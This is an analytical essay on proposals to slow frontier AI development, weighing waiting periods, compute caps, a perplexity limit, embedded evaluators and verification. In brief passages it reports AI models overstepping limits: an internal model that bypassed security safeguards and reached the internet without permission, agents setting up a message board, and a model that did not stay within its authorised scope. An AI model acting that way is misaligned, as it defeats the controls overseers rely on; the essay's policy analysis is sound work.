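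In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much safety benchmarks overlap with general capability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests and found that a single number for each model accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. They then measured how closely that number correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on several benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose almost in step with general capability. Scores on others, such as tests of bias, did not, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They recommended that researchers publish every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability.

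A high correlation suggests that scaling would have reduced the problem anyway, so a developer should not count the improvement as evidence that safety research is catching up. The problem may still matter, and the progress may still be real. If larger models invent fewer facts, users are safer, and Huang's claim that capability and safety largely coincide is correct for that problem. The correlation can also fail to hold, as it did when Astra's reasoning proved harder to monitor than Sol's.

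Whether a developer would have done the work for commercial reasons is a better test of safety research than whether the developer calls it safety. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have much less reason to pay for monitoring that adds 20 per cent to the cost of running a model inside OpenAI, or for an interpretability study that takes a year and changes no product.

Automated research has the same overlap between safety and capabilities. Chen and colleagues published the software that runs their agents, and someone could replace its deception benchmarks with programming tests and use it to search for ways to make models more capable. How much automation helps safety research catch up will depend on the share of automated work that developers assign to safety, which they do not routinely publish.

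## Whether slowing down would help, and whether it could hold

In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing had made little sense at the time, and that the question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?"

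### What the time would be for

The letter called on developers to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and on governments to set up regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power. None of that required a model that could deceive anyone. Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little from six more months with GPT-4, but in November 2026 he was still asking Congress for a regulator and licensed auditors.

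An early pause could also have done harm. If it had achieved nothing, people might have been less willing to try again when models became dangerous. Some people who wanted a halt thought the letter asked for far too little. Yudkowsky refused to sign it for that reason and called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs. In his view, a halt is worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing from it, because it postpones a disaster for as long as it lasts.

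In 2026, Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and what he calls operational excellence, which means running training and security without the kind of mistake that let OpenAI's agents set up a message board. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and is reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment.

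A company can do much of that in six weeks. But six weeks is a short time to find out how far a piece of alignment training generalises, and a very short time for interpretability research. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would suit both better.

Opponents of a slowdown mostly question the motives of those who ask for one. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the investor David Sacks asked why companies needed the government's help to slow down when nothing was stopping them. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Huang suggested that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. None of this bears on whether extra time would improve alignment. Sacks has a point that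 companies can act alone, and Anthropic has since done some of what he said it could do.

### How each brake would work

#### Evaluators inside the company

Most of the proposed limits depend on somebody outside a company knowing what happens inside it. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have desks, badges and laptops at the developer's offices, and permissions mostly comparable to those of the developer's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express. They could see whether a training run had started, or whether staff were using a model that the company had promised not to use.

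Evaluators can report a breach, but they cannot fine anyone or stop a training run. They also see only what they can access through the company's systems, and developers have already withheld some access to protect trade secrets. So evaluators are useful for checking a limit that somebody else enforces, but much less useful for restraining developers on their own.

#### Government power to block a model

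Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if it poses an unacceptable risk. Restricting internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

A regulator could get the decision wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, supports letting a regulator block models, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid them (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The major developers already test their models before release, and Mowshowitz has a more basic worry about what will happen to a company whose model fails.

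A regulator could also abuse the power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This concern is more than theoretical, because the government decided to phase out Anthropic's products after a quarrel over military uses. Written standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would help. Le Pogam also complains that the rules would let established companies keep newcomers out. But the law would apply only to frontier developers, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, so a small company would not face it until it approached the frontier.

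#### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. At one extreme, developers use models to write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any person understanding the process. Amodei proposes a waiting period to separate the two. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

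Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security research, is a small version of this. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A developer could get round such a rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". A regulator could prevent that by counting the total gain since the last model that completed a wait. The exemption is harder to police, because some research helps both safety and capability. A promise to wait 14 days would not slow down a company that would have spent two weeks testing a new model anyway.

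#### Capability thresholds and limits on compute

Amodei's last proposal is to block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match. He would have a qualified agency set the levels and has not suggested any himself. Such thresholds depend on reliable tests, and the software around a model can affect whether it appears to fall above or below a threshold, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer may also not discover that a model has crossed a threshold until after training it.

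Lifland prefers limiting the compute that companies can use for AI research and development. Inspectors can measure compute in advance, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous a model is.

The drawback is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Taking 4.5 and 3, the two together are worth a factor of 13.5 a year. If a cap froze the size of training runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year's progress would take

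ln 13.5 / ln 3 = 2.4 years.

So this cap would slow progress by more than half but not stop it. A cap on research compute might slow it more, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. That cap would have less effect if AI systems became much better at finding algorithms without large experiments.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds with perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki made the proposal on 22 November 2026, and Altman and Brockman adopted it eight days later. To support it, OpenAI published figures that developers usually keep secret. They are log-perplexities, the average loss *L* in nats per token, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's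 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes what OpenAI noticed at each level:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (e^L) | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

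Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems designed the training. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up with them. A limit on perplexity would cover improvements that come from new ideas and need no extra chips, which a cap on compute would miss. Developers can also forecast a model's loss from smaller runs, so they could often tell before training whether the model would cross the limit.

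OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability. For example, developers might have to find a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring before going further. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

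#### Why the scores are hard to compare

Developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. The first splits the text into 250 tokens, so its loss is 200/250 = 0.80 nats per token. The second uses 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 200/200 = 1.00. The second model looks worse, though the two are equally good. Developers could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, which gives 0.20 for both.

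Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model that learned from code like OpenAI's would predict OpenAI's code well without being more capable in general. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the sample is private. If OpenAI published it, a rival could train on it. An independent body could keep a secret sample and run every model on it, but companies would have to let that body test their unreleased models.

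Pachocki himself lists two deeper problems, reported in Mint's *Explained*. First, chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stop at the limit and keep gaining capability through reinforcement learning. Second, nobody knows the lowest loss the data allows. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the reducible loss if that minimum were 0.60, but only a twentieth if it were 0.30. A regulator choosing between 0.70 and 0.68 would therefore not know how large a step it was permitting.

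Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Amodei still welcomed the figures as a step towards a common measure. They could work as one warning among several, but not as the only test in a binding agreement.

### What developers have tried so far

The delays of 2026 stopped some activities and left others alone:

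| When | Developer | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for release, on its latest models, for about two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Sales of existing models and other research |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
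| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; use of each new frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days | Safety and security research |

OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) traces the September pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and by November it was training frontier models again. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra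 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its High level for self-improvement.

Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But Anthropic already had new products on sale when it began holding back releases. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

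The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, none of which limits how fast a company may train models. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that such self-regulation is almost the same as no regulation, and that a catastrophe leaves nobody to compensate. Auditors could still make the accord useful if they publish what they find.

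#### What rivals and investors did

Google did not announce a comparable delay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says leads an index of coding agents. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay 12 days after Neon's release, so the releases could not have been a response to it. Developers also plan such models months ahead, so these releases are weak evidence of how Google will treat a rival that slows down.

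Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, after an unsettled first week of trading. One day's price cannot show whether investors liked the delay, because they may also have been reacting to the rest of the essay or to the wider market. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as traders noticed the passage.

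### How much time a delay buys

Amodei estimates that China is six to twelve months behind. If a developer stopped completely for six weeks while its rival kept working, it would lose a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a twelve-month lead. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

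Anthropic did not stand still, though. Its researchers continued smaller experiments and could have a better training method ready by January. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would push back dangerous capabilities. For the two waiting periods, the table shows the delay until AI could automate nearly all white-collar work, and what share of a lead would disappear if American developers waited and Chinese developers kept their pace:

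| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2% | About 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 4 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 58 to 83% | 29 to 42% |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. For the longest wait, he assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. That rule would delay the full automation of AI research itself by only about two months.

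The waits gain more time than the single delay because they apply to each generation, but less than simple addition suggests. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calculated a total of 6 × 14 = 84 days by assuming that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before losing control and that nothing would happen during each wait. Lifland's estimate is a third of this, presumably because people and older models keep working while the new model waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

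If these estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic's November delay is of very little use as extra time. It may be more useful as practice, and for the security work it allows before there is a valuable new model to steal. The only measure in the table that gains several months could also use up most of a six-month lead.

### Objections to slowing down

#### Rivals would catch up

Anthropic itself raised this objection in June 2026, saying that a pause by one developer alone would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

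Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a position its followers call SURA. Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it. A company that stopped would give up its influence at the frontier, but its warning might be much more convincing than an essay from a company that kept building. No leading developer has tried this, so nobody can say which effect would be larger.

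Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what the United States should do first in dealing with China. Amodei would use export controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he expects would make both governments readier to negotiate. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland would first pause AI research, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

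Lifland's order fits the arithmetic above better. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and no current estimate puts the United States that far ahead. But his order depends on China treating a pause as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up. Amodei's order risks leaving negotiations until after the most dangerous systems exist.

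#### Chips and ideas would pile up

A limit on the size of training runs does not stop factories from making chips. Researchers call the hardware that accumulates under such a limit a compute overhang. When the limit ends, developers could use all of it at once, and capability might jump. Safety researchers would then have no intermediate models to study.

The size of the jump depends on how long the limit lasts. If the largest run would normally grow fourfold a year, a two-year freeze would allow the next run to be 16 times as large as the last. A six-week freeze would allow it to be about 17 per cent larger (4^(6/52) ≈ 1.17). Anthropic's delay therefore creates very little overhang, while a long freeze that ends suddenly could create a lot.

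New algorithms could add to the jump, since researchers would keep finding them during a freeze. But a long freeze might also reduce orders for chips, which would make the stock smaller than the simple calculation implies. A regulator could respond to the jump by raising the limit in steps, so that developers would still have to train and study the intermediate models. Two months after the pause letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of something similar, an agreement to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate each year. Waiting periods avoid most of the jump, because developers keep using their chips.

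#### Agreements could break competition law

If two companies agree to hold back better products, customers have less choice, whatever the companies' reasons. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the September proposals "a cartel by any other name". American courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court held that an association could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

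That ruling is a problem for anyone who argues that developers must agree to slow down because competition makes them careless. But it does not forbid every kind of coordination. Each company can delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did, and companies can usually agree on technical safety standards more easily than on when to release products. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body that would work with federal agencies. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Altman is therefore right that companies can begin without an exemption, but an agreement on the speed of development would be much safer for them legally if they had one.

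#### Nobody could tell who was cheating

Anthropic's conditions in June included that each developer be able to verify that the others had stopped. A very large pretraining run is difficult to hide because it needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023, OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use could make an international limit workable. But much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning and small experiments, which developers can spread among other jobs. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would have to know what staff had asked a model to do.

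That kind of access is possible inside one country, if evaluators can read a company's records. It is much harder between the United States and China, because each government would worry about spying. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely for this reason.

Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If inspectors needed two months to notice a forbidden training run, an honest country could respond in time with a six-month lead but not with a one-month lead. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while the United States had a clear lead.

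#### Delay postpones the benefits

Andreessen argues that any slowdown will lead to deaths. That objection applies to pacing too, but the harm from a short delay is limited. Doctors and researchers keep the models they have, and if Anthropic's pretraining delay sets capability back by two or three days, it postpones the benefits by about as long.

A longer delay has to reduce the danger enough to be worth it. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 per cent. Suppose people would otherwise enjoy its benefits for 50 years, a disaster would remove all of them, and a year's delay leaves 49. Waiting is better if it reduces the chance of disaster by *d*, where

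(0.75 + *d*) × 49 > 0.75 × 50, which gives *d* > 0.015.

To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from 25 per cent to below about 23.5. This calculation leaves out the harm a disaster would do beyond the lost benefits, so a smaller reduction would probably be enough. It also treats a benefit as equally valuable whoever receives it, although people who die during the extra year would miss the benefits entirely.

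This calculation will not persuade people who think the danger is already small, or those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, doubt that another year of study would reduce it.

### What the January decision could show

Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. If it postpones again while Google and OpenAI continue to release models, that would be good evidence that it can put its safety standards ahead of competition for longer than six weeks. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn less, because they won't be able to tell whether it met its standards or quietly relaxed them. Anthropic could make the decision more informative by publishing the standards beforehand and letting its embedded evaluators say whether it met them.

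If the January run is much larger than the one Anthropic planned for November, or uses better methods developed in the meantime, the company will have made up for some of the delay.

Researchers will need results from the finished model to tell whether the extra time improved safety, ideally with a forecast Anthropic made before the delay for comparison. Anthropic could also report what its staff found during each 14-day wait. If they repeatedly found faults that would otherwise have affected the next model, a longer wait would be easier to justify. If they found nothing over several generations, either the models are in better shape than critics fear or two weeks is too short to tell.
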